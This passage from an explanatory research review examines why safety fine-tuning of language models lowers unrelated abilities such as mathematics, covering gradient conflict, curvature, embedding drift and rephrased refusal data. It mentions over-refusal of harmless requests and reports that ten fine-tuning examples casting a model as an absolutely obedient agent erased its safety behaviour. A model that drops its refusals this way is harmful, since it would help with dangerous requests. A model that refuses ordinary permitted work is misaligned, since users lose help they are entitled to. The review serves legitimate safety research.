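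Zheng and colleagues used just ten examples to restore a model's lost safety training, rather than an unrelated ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with a perfect safety score on a set of harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent lowered the score to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because a chat model might be able to learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had never done so before.

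Zheng and colleagues argue that good performance requires both knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. In their account, the first training steps on a new task undo the alignment, partly because the new task's gradients conflict with the old task's, but leave most of the knowledge in place. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while it was training on a later one.

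### How new answers can hide old facts

Palit and colleagues worked out how a loss like this can happen and then partly reverse itself. They also used invented people, but for every attribute they randomly split the possible answers into two lists, A and B. For hometowns, list A might include Boston and Denver, and list B might include Lyon. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on 2,000 people with answers from list A and 2,000 with answers from list B. Then they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from list B.

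The model's recall of the list A people collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered, even though the training never included those people again, before slowly declining. Its recall of the original list B people barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that behaves in the same way. It represents each question by a vector called a key:

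$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All the questions share the vector μ, as they might share the words "the hometown of", and $e_i$ is specific to one person. The number α sets how much the questions have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get an internal state, then uses that state to score each possible answer.

At the start of fine-tuning, the network's guesses for the new people are spread over both lists, but all the right answers are in list B. Every new example therefore pushes the internal state in a direction that favours list B. Changing the weights for one question also changes the state for every other question, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Two different people's keys overlap by about α, so the state for an old question changes at the rate

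$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where δ̄ is the average gradient over the new examples. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old representations move together.

A made-up example shows how the common shift hides a fact without erasing it. Suppose the network gives Boston, the right answer for an old person, a score of 5, Denver 3 and Lyon 2. If these are the only options, Boston has a probability of 84%. The shift adds 4 to the score of every answer in list B, which raises Lyon to 6. Boston's probability drops to 26%, and the network answers Lyon. But Boston still scores two points more than Denver, and without the shift the network would answer Boston again.

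The shift partly goes away because of normalization. Like all transformers, the simple network rescales its internal states to a standard length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part specific to each person. At first this helps with the new people, since their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned which answer belongs to which new person, the shift interferes, and further training reduces it, making the old facts readable again. Meanwhile, each old representation also accumulates small changes that nothing reverses, and these cause the slow decline at the end.

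The transformer's behaviour fits this account closely. When its recall was at its lowest, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in list A for 86% of the old facts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in its scores, the collapse disappeared. Changing the step size and batch size moved the low point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then, as one would expect if learning the individual facts ends the collapse.

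They then tested OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. They fine-tuned it either on 250 invented people with randomly assigned answers or on real products and their manufacturers. At several points they removed the largest single component of the total change in each of 112 weight matrices, which should carry most of the common shift.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, component removed | New facts recalled | New facts, component removed |
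|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

OLMo recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning, so removing one component undid most of the loss. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this for the products, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an earlier version that knew as many new facts. The edited model recalled 7 to 15 percentage points more of the old facts.

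Without the edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered after training on the invented people but kept declining after training on the products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to products giving clues about their makers. If the product is a car, the answer is probably a carmaker, so a shared push towards certain answers stays useful and there is no training pressure to remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

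### Would refusals have the same effect?

Palit and colleagues didn't train any model to refuse, so applying their mechanism to refusal training is an inference. Uniform refusals, such as those in DirectRefusal, look like an extreme case of new answers concentrated in one region. Harmful and harmless requests also share features, such as the formatting that marks a user's message, so a push towards refusal could carry over to a mathematics problem. The model might then begin to refuse the problem, or cut its reasoning short, while its weights still contain everything needed to solve it.

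If this is right, the ability may not come back by itself. In the experiments with invented people, the shift reversed because the model eventually had to learn a different answer for each person. Refusals are more like the products than the invented people, because a model that gives the same refusal to every request has no such details to learn. Continued training on refusals would therefore do little to reverse the shift.

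A good test would be to apply the same edit, removing one component of each weight change, to a model trained on DirectRefusal. If this restored much of the model's mathematics score, the lost ability was hidden. A failure would be harder to interpret, because solving a competition problem takes thousands of tokens, and a mechanism that applies to recalling a fact in one step may not apply to such long solutions.

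### Fast suppression and slow drift

Hidden abilities don't necessarily last. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long an ability survives inside a model after disappearing from its output. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which a symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those into another pair, and so on for four levels. In their main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

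The models soon stopped producing the three missing expansions, which had made up half of their output, but they could still interpret them. When one appeared earlier in a sequence, a model represented it almost exactly like its permitted synonyms and predicted the next token just as well. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more training, when their internal representations had drifted.

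The two changes also depend differently on the step size, usually called the learning rate and written η. Luo and colleagues used an optimizer called Adam, which makes each update to a weight roughly η in size. If successive updates all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in *t* steps. If their directions are random, many of them cancel out and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance *D* is therefore

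$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

Across a tenfold range of learning rates η, the time needed to suppress the missing expansions was proportional to 1/η, while the time needed for the representations to change was proportional to 1/η². This suggests that a consistent push from the training data suppresses the behaviour, while the representations decay through accumulated random noise. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that training stopped suppressing an expansion once it was unlikely enough. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

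Suppose that at a certain learning rate a behaviour disappears after 1,000 steps and the representations fail after 100,000. When the behaviour disappears, the model is 1% of the way to losing the underlying ability. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour disappears after 10,000 steps and the representations fail after 10 million, so the model is only 0.1% of the way there when the behaviour disappears. About a tenth as much drift has occurred by that point. (The weights have moved about a third as far, because under random updates the distance grows with the square root of time.) A lower learning rate therefore gives the same suppression with less lasting damage, but training takes longer.

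The pattern also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French didn't deteriorate quickly until after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before the deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily if they waited longer. English and Turkish gave a similar result. In two coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to prefer certain code formatting, output and internal representations changed on separate timescales only in some cases.

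Safety data usually contains no mathematics, just as the English data contained no French, so a short safety run may hide mathematical ability rather than erase it. The harmful abilities that the training targets may survive too. Luo and colleagues point out that suppressing an unwanted behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the representations behind it. A brief retraining that restores a model's mathematical ability could therefore also make it help with dangerous requests again, and anyone who tries it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

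## How do safety updates damage weights and features that other abilities use?

Safety fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, and this can raise the loss on such a task in two ways. The update may push the weights in the opposite direction from the one the task needs, or it may move them away from values that were close to ideal for it. Experiments have found both effects, but few of them used safety data. A similar conflict can arise in the model's activations, where many features share a limited number of dimensions.

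### Gradient conflict

Write $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $g_A$ for the gradient of the loss on another ability, such as mathematics. One training step moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{safe}}$. Over a short enough distance, the ability's loss behaves like a straight slope, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives its change:

$$L_A(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_A^\top g_{\text{safe}}$$

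The right-hand side contains the inner product of the two gradients, which multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. The safety step also lowers the ability's loss if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict.

Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of an ability's loss is (1, 0), so that loss rises with the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. The gradient of the safety loss is (−0.6, 0.8). A safety training step of size η moves against this gradient, which raises the first weight by 0.6η and lowers the second by 0.8η. The inner product of the two gradients is −0.6, so the step raises the ability's loss by 0.6η. If η is 0.1, the ability's loss rises by 0.06 and the safety loss falls by about 0.1. The change to the first weight causes all of the increase in the ability's loss but only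 36% of the safety improvement, which is why some remedies try to remove the conflicting part of each update.

Sun and colleagues use this expansion to explain part of the alignment tax. In *SAVeR²*, a different team (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same leading term for reasoning models trained on safety and reasoning problems together. Their formula also has a remainder that grows with the square of the step size, which is tiny for one small step but can matter a great deal over a whole training run.

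### Does conflict predict what a model forgets?

If the formula is right, a model should first forget the items whose gradients conflict most with the new training. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and checked which of the others it then forgot. Among the questions with a negative inner product, they compared the most strongly negative third with the third closest to zero.

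On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the questions with strongly negative values and 0.9% of those with values near zero. On a set of school science questions, the smallest Llama model forgot 100% and 6.6%, respectively. The gap was clear in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

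This supports the formula, but conflict may not explain the whole gap. The inner product depends on the size of the gradients as well as their directions, and a question the model only just got right has a large gradient. The model can easily lose answers like that whatever it trains on next. Comparing questions the model had answered with equal confidence would help separate the two explanations.

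The conflict was also spread across many weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, 50.4% of the weights contributed negatively to the inner product and 49.6% contributed positively. The positive contributions totaled +710 and cancelled more than half of the negative total of −1,242, leaving a net conflict of −532.

#### Conflict in safety training

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) used real safety data to measure the conflict between safety and general ability in individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let each token draw information from other tokens. For each head, they computed one gradient from 500 harmful requests and another from 500 MMLU questions, and scored how far the two pointed in opposite directions. They multiplied this score by a measure of how much the model's general ability depends on the head,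 compared with how much its refusals do.

They then trained either all the heads or a quarter of them on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmless. In the table, ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and safety is the average rate of resisting harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, on three tests.

| Model | Score | Before | All heads | Highest-conflict quarter | Random quarter | Lowest-conflict quarter |
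|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ability | 66.1% | 36.8% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| | Safety | 67.2% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ability | 76.9% | 49.9% | 54.8% | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| | Safety | 57.3% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Ability | 35.5% | 26.1% | 19.3% | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| | Safety | 50.1% | 73.0% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 65.1% |

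Changing the high-conflict heads lowered Qwen's ability score by 22.1 points. Changing the low-conflict heads lowered it by only 3.6 points and also made the model safer than changing the high-conflict heads did. Llama showed a similar pattern with smaller differences. Mistral lost much less ability when the low-conflict heads were changed, but it also gained less safety, so part of the smaller loss may only reflect a weaker safety effect.

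Most of Qwen's loss was in mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, fell from 91.0% to 36.2% with the high-conflict heads and to 83.8% with the low-conflict ones. The two versions were less than three points apart on MMLU, which is odd because MMLU supplied the gradients for the conflict scores. High-scoring heads seem to be important for several abilities. Because the scores combine gradient conflict with that importance, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conflict.

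#### Why small cosines can matter

Researchers often report the conflict between two gradients as a cosine, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In a large model, a cosine near zero does not always mean that the gradients are unrelated.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction that leads from a safety-trained model's weights back to its earlier ones. Across all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006, even where there was a significant correlation. That is small, but roughly 200 times the 0.00003 typical of two random directions in a space of a billion weights, and a small conflict that recurs at every step can add up.

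### Why training can damage a well-learned skill

The first-order formula misses something. A model that has learned a skill thoroughly is near a minimum of that skill's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The inner product is then close to zero as well, whatever the safety gradient looks like, and the formula predicts almost no damage. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argued that forgetting then depends on the next term of the expansion:

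$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here δ is the total change in the weights, and *H*, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the ability's loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of that loss, this second term can't be negative, so moving the weights either raises the loss or, in a completely flat direction, leaves it unchanged.

Take the two-weight model again, but suppose that it has learned the ability perfectly, so the ability's gradient is zero. The loss curves steeply along the first weight, with a curvature of 10, and gently along the second, with a curvature of 0.1. The same safety step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (0.06, −0.08), which raises the ability's loss by

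$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10 \times 0.06^2 + 0.1 \times 0.08^2\right) \approx 0.018$$

Reversing the safety gradient would do the same damage. Ten steps in the same direction would move the weights ten times as far as one step and raise the loss by 1.8, a hundred times as much.

The step also creates a gradient conflict. Before the step, the ability's gradient is zero, so a developer who checked for conflict only before safety training would have found none. After the step, the ability's gradient is (0.6, −0.008), and its inner product with the safety gradient is about −0.37.

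#### Evidence for curvature

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured the first-order and curvature terms of the damage in small image networks that learned to distinguish one pair of categories, then another. In the three setups where the network had learned the first task well, its gradient on that task was only 2% to 7% as large as its gradient on the second. After 20 steps of training on the second task, curvature accounted for 65% to 90% of the estimated damage. In a fourth setup, the network never got past 78% accuracy on average. Its gradient on the first task was 38% to 94% as large as on the second, and the first-order term accounted for 23% to 57% of the estimated damage.

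These networks had fewer than 300,000 weights, and Kwapong trained them with plain gradient descent rather than Adam, so the percentages probably don't carry over to language models. But the dependence on how well the network has learned the old task should carry over. A language model that solves half of a set of competition problems is between the two cases, so both terms may matter.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the curvature term on language models with 60 million parameters. After fine-tuning the models on code, they compared the actual rise in loss on pretraining text with the rise predicted from curvature alone. The prediction was usually too high, so it worked as a rough upper limit. It was most accurate when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate.

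Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature to test whether this affected forgetting. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep its loss low even after small, harmful changes to its weights. A 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way forgot 80% less than an ordinary one when both had learned the code equally well. They then applied the method to OLMo-2-1B, but only for a final stretch of pretraining. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction tuning, but didn't help after fine-tuning on text about music.

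The flatter models also lost less ability when the researchers added random noise to their weights or rounded the weights to four bits. Noise and rounding have no training objective, so gradient conflict can't explain the damage. Ordinary models became more sensitive to such changes the longer they were pretrained. If the same is true of large models, longer pretraining may make them both more capable and easier to damage.

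Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on two tasks in turn. One task was a set of science or common-sense questions, and the other was a safety task, such as recognizing toxic statements or answering questions without social bias. The curvature of the loss after the first task explained 85% of the variation in how much the model forgot during the second.

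When the safety task came second, it lowered the score on the first task by about one point or less in six of nine pairs, and by 7 to 17 points in the other three. But labelling a statement as toxic is different from refusing a request, so we can't infer from these figures how much refusal training would lower scores on other tasks.

Some evidence also comes from the opposite problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that picking training examples with less gradient conflict reduced the loss of safety but didn't eliminate it. We would expect this if conflict and curvature both do damage.

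### Tokens missing from the new data

Some of the damage has a more specific location. A language model's last layer stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of this vector with its internal state *h*, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the right next token is *y*, the gradient for the vector of any token *t* is

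$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to *t*, and the term in square brackets counts as 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pulls the right token's vector towards *h* and pushes every other vector away from it. A token that never appears in the new data gets nothing but pushes. They are tiny, but they nearly always point the same way.

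These pushes would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose the model gives an absent token a probability of 0.0001. The gradient for its vector is very small, but Adam divides it by an equally small number, so the vector moves nearly as far as it would with a large gradient.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced a large share of forgetting to this drift. They trained six models on Korean text and measured how much the models' loss rose on English and code. Then they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at its original values. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output embeddings that had the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing weights with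 equally small gradients in the body of the network removed almost none of it. The sixth model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its normal learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

The effect depended on which tokens the new data left out. When Han and colleagues instead fine-tuned two of the models on English instructions, whose vocabulary was already familiar, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, reduced it by 28% to 40%, but the models also learned less.

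#### Could refusals do the same?

Neither Han and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues used safety data, so the link to refusal training is an inference. Digits, mathematical symbols and words in other languages hardly ever appear as the right next token in DirectRefusal's uniform answers. SafeChain's longer, more varied answers leave out fewer tokens, which might be one reason training on them did less harm. But safety runs are much shorter than the Korean training, which ran for 40 million tokens, so the drift would have less time to build up.

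The multilingual results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became much worse at mathematics in Thai, which was not in its safety data, but also in Bengali, which was, so something besides missing tokens must have contributed.

Han and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by raising ε, a small constant that the Adam optimizer adds to the number it divides by. They raised it only for the output embeddings, which slows the vectors with tiny gradients and leaves the rest of the model's training unchanged. Across seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting caused by Korean text, without clearly hurting learning. It should be easy to try in safety fine-tuning.

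Correcting the drift after training was much less successful. Subtracting the drift shared by the absent tokens recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. Other changes to those vectors had partly compensated for the shared drift during training, so removing only the shared drift didn't restore the original behaviour. Palit and colleagues had more success with OLMo 2, but they edited weight matrices throughout the network rather than the vectors of absent tokens.

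### Many features in few dimensions

Abilities can also interfere with each other in the activations. A common hypothesis is that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that moving further in that direction strengthens the feature. A model probably has many more features than dimensions. It can still represent them all if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

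A plane has room for only two feature directions at right angles, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a cosine of −0.5, so strengthening one feature by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. The overlaps are smaller in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. But a model with many features has many of these small overlaps, so a safety update that shifts the activations to change one feature will slightly disturb others too.

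Young cites *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) as evidence that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space. Finer distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is about homework or about making something dangerous, may need several directions. A single main direction could help explain over-refusal, since training that shifts activations along it for every request would also make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

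Refusal can correspond to a single direction in the activations without having its own set of weights, and producing that direction may require many weight changes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which different kinds of fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It found that helpful and harmful training data changed the weights in strongly overlapping directions, with no distinct set for safety. The shared directions seemed to be involved in all kinds of learning.

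*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) similarly found that the neurons that mattered most for safety were largely the same ones that mattered for helpfulness, but the two kinds of training needed them to be active in different patterns. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from a safety-trained model into a helpfulness-trained one, the second model became safer and less helpful. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. This is better evidence of competition than overlap alone, because changing the shared neurons changed both behaviours. However, the experiment measured general helpfulness, and the neurons used for algebra might overlap much less with those used for safety.

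### Young's theory of the tax

Young's theory turns the overlap between features into a number. If *v* and *c* are the safety and ability directions behind Young's frontier, both of length 1, and α is still the angle between them, the alignment tax rate is

$$\tau = (v \cdot c)^2 = \cos^2\alpha$$

With several abilities, τ is the squared length of the part of *v* that lies in the space their directions span. The rest of *v* is at right angles to every ability, so the model can move that way without affecting any of them. With training limited to a shift of *B*, the largest safety gain that leaves the abilities unchanged is

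$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

This is the point on the frontier where the change in ability is zero.

Suppose the cosine between the safety and mathematics directions has a magnitude of 0.3. The tax rate is then 0.09, and the model can get √0.91, or about 95%, of the maximum safety gain without any change in mathematics. If the cosine is negative, getting the last 5% requires moving straight along the safety direction, which lowers mathematical ability by 0.3*B*, so a developer might reasonably stop at 95%.

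Small overlaps can add up, though. If ten abilities at right angles to one another each had a cosine of 0.3 with safety, each would have a tax rate of 0.09, for a total of 0.9. Only √0.1, or about 32%, of the safety gain would then be possible without changing any of those abilities. A model may therefore have a low tax rate on every benchmark and still have little room to become safer without changing its abilities.

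#### What happens in wider models

Young also asks how the rate changes with a model's width *d*, the number of dimensions in its activations:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

The first part, τ₀, comes from abilities that are inherently related to safety, and it doesn't shrink as models grow. Young suggests persuasive writing as an example. Persuading and manipulating people may both depend on understanding a reader's beliefs and choosing an emotional appeal, so a model might be unable to lose one skill without losing some of the other.

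The second part, *R(d)*, comes from unrelated features that overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate. If *m* abilities overlap with safety by chance, *R(d)* is about *m*/*d*. With 100 abilities and a width of 4,096, it is 0.024, and doubling the width halves it to 0.012. If mathematics also had a built-in cosine of 0.3 with safety, doubling the width would reduce the total rate only from about 0.114 to 0.102, because the contribution from mathematics, 0.3² = 0.09, would stay the same. If the number of abilities grew in proportion to the width, *R(d)* wouldn't shrink.

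A researcher could test this prediction by measuring the rate for each ability across a family of models and seeing which rates fall with width and which level off. Young proposes this experiment but doesn't run it. Existing comparisons of small and large models don't settle the question because they measured test scores rather than angles, and their results were mixed. The formula for the second part assumes that features are packed at random, but real models learn structured representations.

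#### How well the theory holds up

The tax rate is the square of the cosine, so it measures how strongly safety and an ability are coupled but not whether the ability improves or declines. A full step in the safety direction lowers the ability by 0.3*B* if the cosine is −0.3 and raises it by 0.3*B* if the cosine is +0.3, but the tax rate is 0.09 in both cases. Even a rate of 1 can mean that safety and the ability rise together, so predicting damage with the theory requires the cosine with its sign.

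*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimated a safety direction and a direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning in two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The cosine between the two directions was negative throughout the middle and later layers, as a safety tax would require, and its average size was about 0.13. With that value, Young's formula gives a tax rate of 0.017, so about 99% of the safety gain would come without loss of reasoning ability.

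That does not contradict s1.1-32B's loss of 30.9 points, although it may seem to. The frontier describes the best possible update, and ordinary fine-tuning is not guaranteed to achieve it. DirectRefusal may have moved the activations a long way in directions that did not improve safety. The theory also measures ability as distance along a direction, and there is no known way to convert that distance into points on a mathematics test.

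Young shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier results, including the loss of reasoning that Huang and colleagues found. Young explains that loss by supposing that reasoning overlaps with safety more than other abilities do, but didn't measure the overlap. As Young acknowledges, any theory with an adjustable angle could fit these results after the fact. The theory also assumes that the model represents safety and ability as straight directions, and that these directions stay fixed while training moves the activations. These assumptions are more plausible for a small update than for one that makes a model refuse almost everything.

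Another problem is that Young's formula has no curvature term. It defines an ability's direction as the gradient of its score, scaled to length 1. If the model has learned a skill well, the average gradient may be close to zero, and scaling it up could yield a direction that is mostly noise. The theory might then predict no loss for a skill that any large movement would damage. A fair test would measure the signed cosines for several abilities before safety training, record how far the activations move, and check whether the most negative cosines predict the largest losses better than distance alone does.

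## Why do some safety examples do more damage than others?

The leading explanation is that a safety example does more damage the less it resembles what the model would have written. When one reasoning model rephrased a set of refusals before training on them, it avoided about three-quarters of the loss in unrelated abilities. Experiments on other tasks also suggest that models forget less when they learn from their own newly generated answers, as in reinforcement learning. But resemblance only loosely predicts damage, and reinforcement learning for safety has still lowered some models' scores on unrelated tests by several points.

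### Measuring the distance

Suppose a model has four possible replies to a harmful request. It complies 70% of the time, refuses chattily 20% of the time, refuses formally 9% of the time, and says "I should not answer this question!" 1% of the time. A developer who wants it never to comply can train it towards any mixture of the three refusals. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give the KL divergence from the original model for each choice:

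$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

Here *p* is the original model, *r* is the mixture of safe answers that the training aims for, and α is the total probability that *p* gives to safe answers. The distribution *p*⁺ is *p* with the unsafe answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 100%.

In the example, α is 0.3, so every target requires a change of at least −log 0.3 = 1.20. The target that requires the smallest change keeps the model's refusals in their original proportions: 67% chatty, 30% formal and 3% the fixed sentence. Training the model to give the fixed sentence every time requires a change of 4.61, nearly four times as large, and makes the model no safer.

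The formula covers only the replies to harmful requests. The hypothesis is that a bigger change in those replies also does more damage to other abilities, such as mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares two models that learned from demonstrations by Qwen3-32B, and Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is related to Qwen3-32B. But the Gemma model had already been through instruction tuning, so it may also have had more abilities to lose.

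### Rephrasing the refusals

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on safety data in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, prompts the model to rewrite, in its own words, each chain of thought and answer in an existing safety dataset. They keep the original text if a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or discusses the rewriting task. They then train the model on the resulting dataset with ordinary SFT.

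They applied this to s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, with three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about safety policies for several paragraphs. R1-ACT has 959 examples, each with an assessment of whether the request is harmful, followed by a refusal or an answer. In the table, ability is the average score on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three tests, one of them made up of jailbreaks.

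| Training data | Ability, original text | Ability, rephrased | Safety, original text | Safety, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on ability and 38.3% on safety. Rephrasing DirectRefusal therefore cut the loss of ability from 39.3 points to 9.1, but it also made the model somewhat easier to jailbreak, with safe responses on the jailbreak test falling from 98.8% to 91.2%. The same happened with s1.1-32B. Its ability fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rephrased ones, but its resistance to jailbreaks was 91.6% with the original refusals and only 82.0% with the rephrased ones. Some of the recovered ability may therefore have come from giving up safety.

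In an example from the paper, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." If this rewrite is typical, longer reasoning can't explain the improvement, because the new reasoning is also a single sentence.

Rephrasing might instead help by adding variety. It makes the examples more natural for the model, but it also turns a thousand copies of one sentence into many different sentences. R1-ACT's harmful examples also end their reasoning with a fixed statement, and rephrasing helped there too. STAR-1 has no such statement, and rephrasing it gained only 3.4 points. A good control would be to have an unrelated model do the rephrasing, which would add variety without matching the trained model's style.

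#### The correlation with distribution shift

Xie and colleagues also measured how far each trained model had moved from the original model by comparing the two models' answers to MATH-500 problems. As they raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the rephrased share from none to all, the answers became more similar and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

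This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer, so the similarity score partly measures the damage it is supposed to explain. A better test would measure how improbable each training example is under the original model and check whether this predicts the loss of ability. The results are also noisy. Training on 600 unrephrased examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

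### How far to trust the scores

Xie and colleagues limited each model to 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, which is not much for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 57.4%. The reasoning model probably scored lower because it often ran out of tokens or gave its answer in a form the test couldn't score. Reasoning training is unlikely to have wiped out half of its knowledge.

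The chat model's scores are suspicious too. It got 60.4% on GSM8K, but Qin and colleagues measured 90.0% for the same model on the English part of MGSM, whose problems come from GSM8K. It got only 19.2% on MATH-500.

Some of the losses after safety training also seem to come from models not giving an answer. R1-ACT lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 4.3%, less than half the score expected from guessing among ten options. In 859 of R1-ACT's 959 examples, the reasoning leads to an empty answer, so the model may have learned to leave the answer blank. Refusals could account for more of the loss. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 kept repeating stock sentences from the safety data. They attribute the low word overlap between the models' answers before and after training to this repetition, which suggests that the models refused some of the mathematics problems.

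The token limit penalizes long answers, so it may have hurt the original model more than a safety-trained model that cuts its reasoning short. In that case, the true loss is larger than the measured one. The limit would exaggerate the loss only if safety training made the model write longer answers.

Leaving out MMLU-Pro doesn't change the main result. On the other three tests, s1.1-7B averaged 67.4% before safety training, 20.9% after DirectRefusal and 58.2% after the rephrased version. Rephrasing therefore probably helps, but how much is uncertain because measurements of the damage differ between studies. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal lowered its MATH-500 score by 18.2 points in Xie and colleagues' tests and by 42.8 points in Huang and colleagues' earlier ones.

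### Ten examples are enough for refusal

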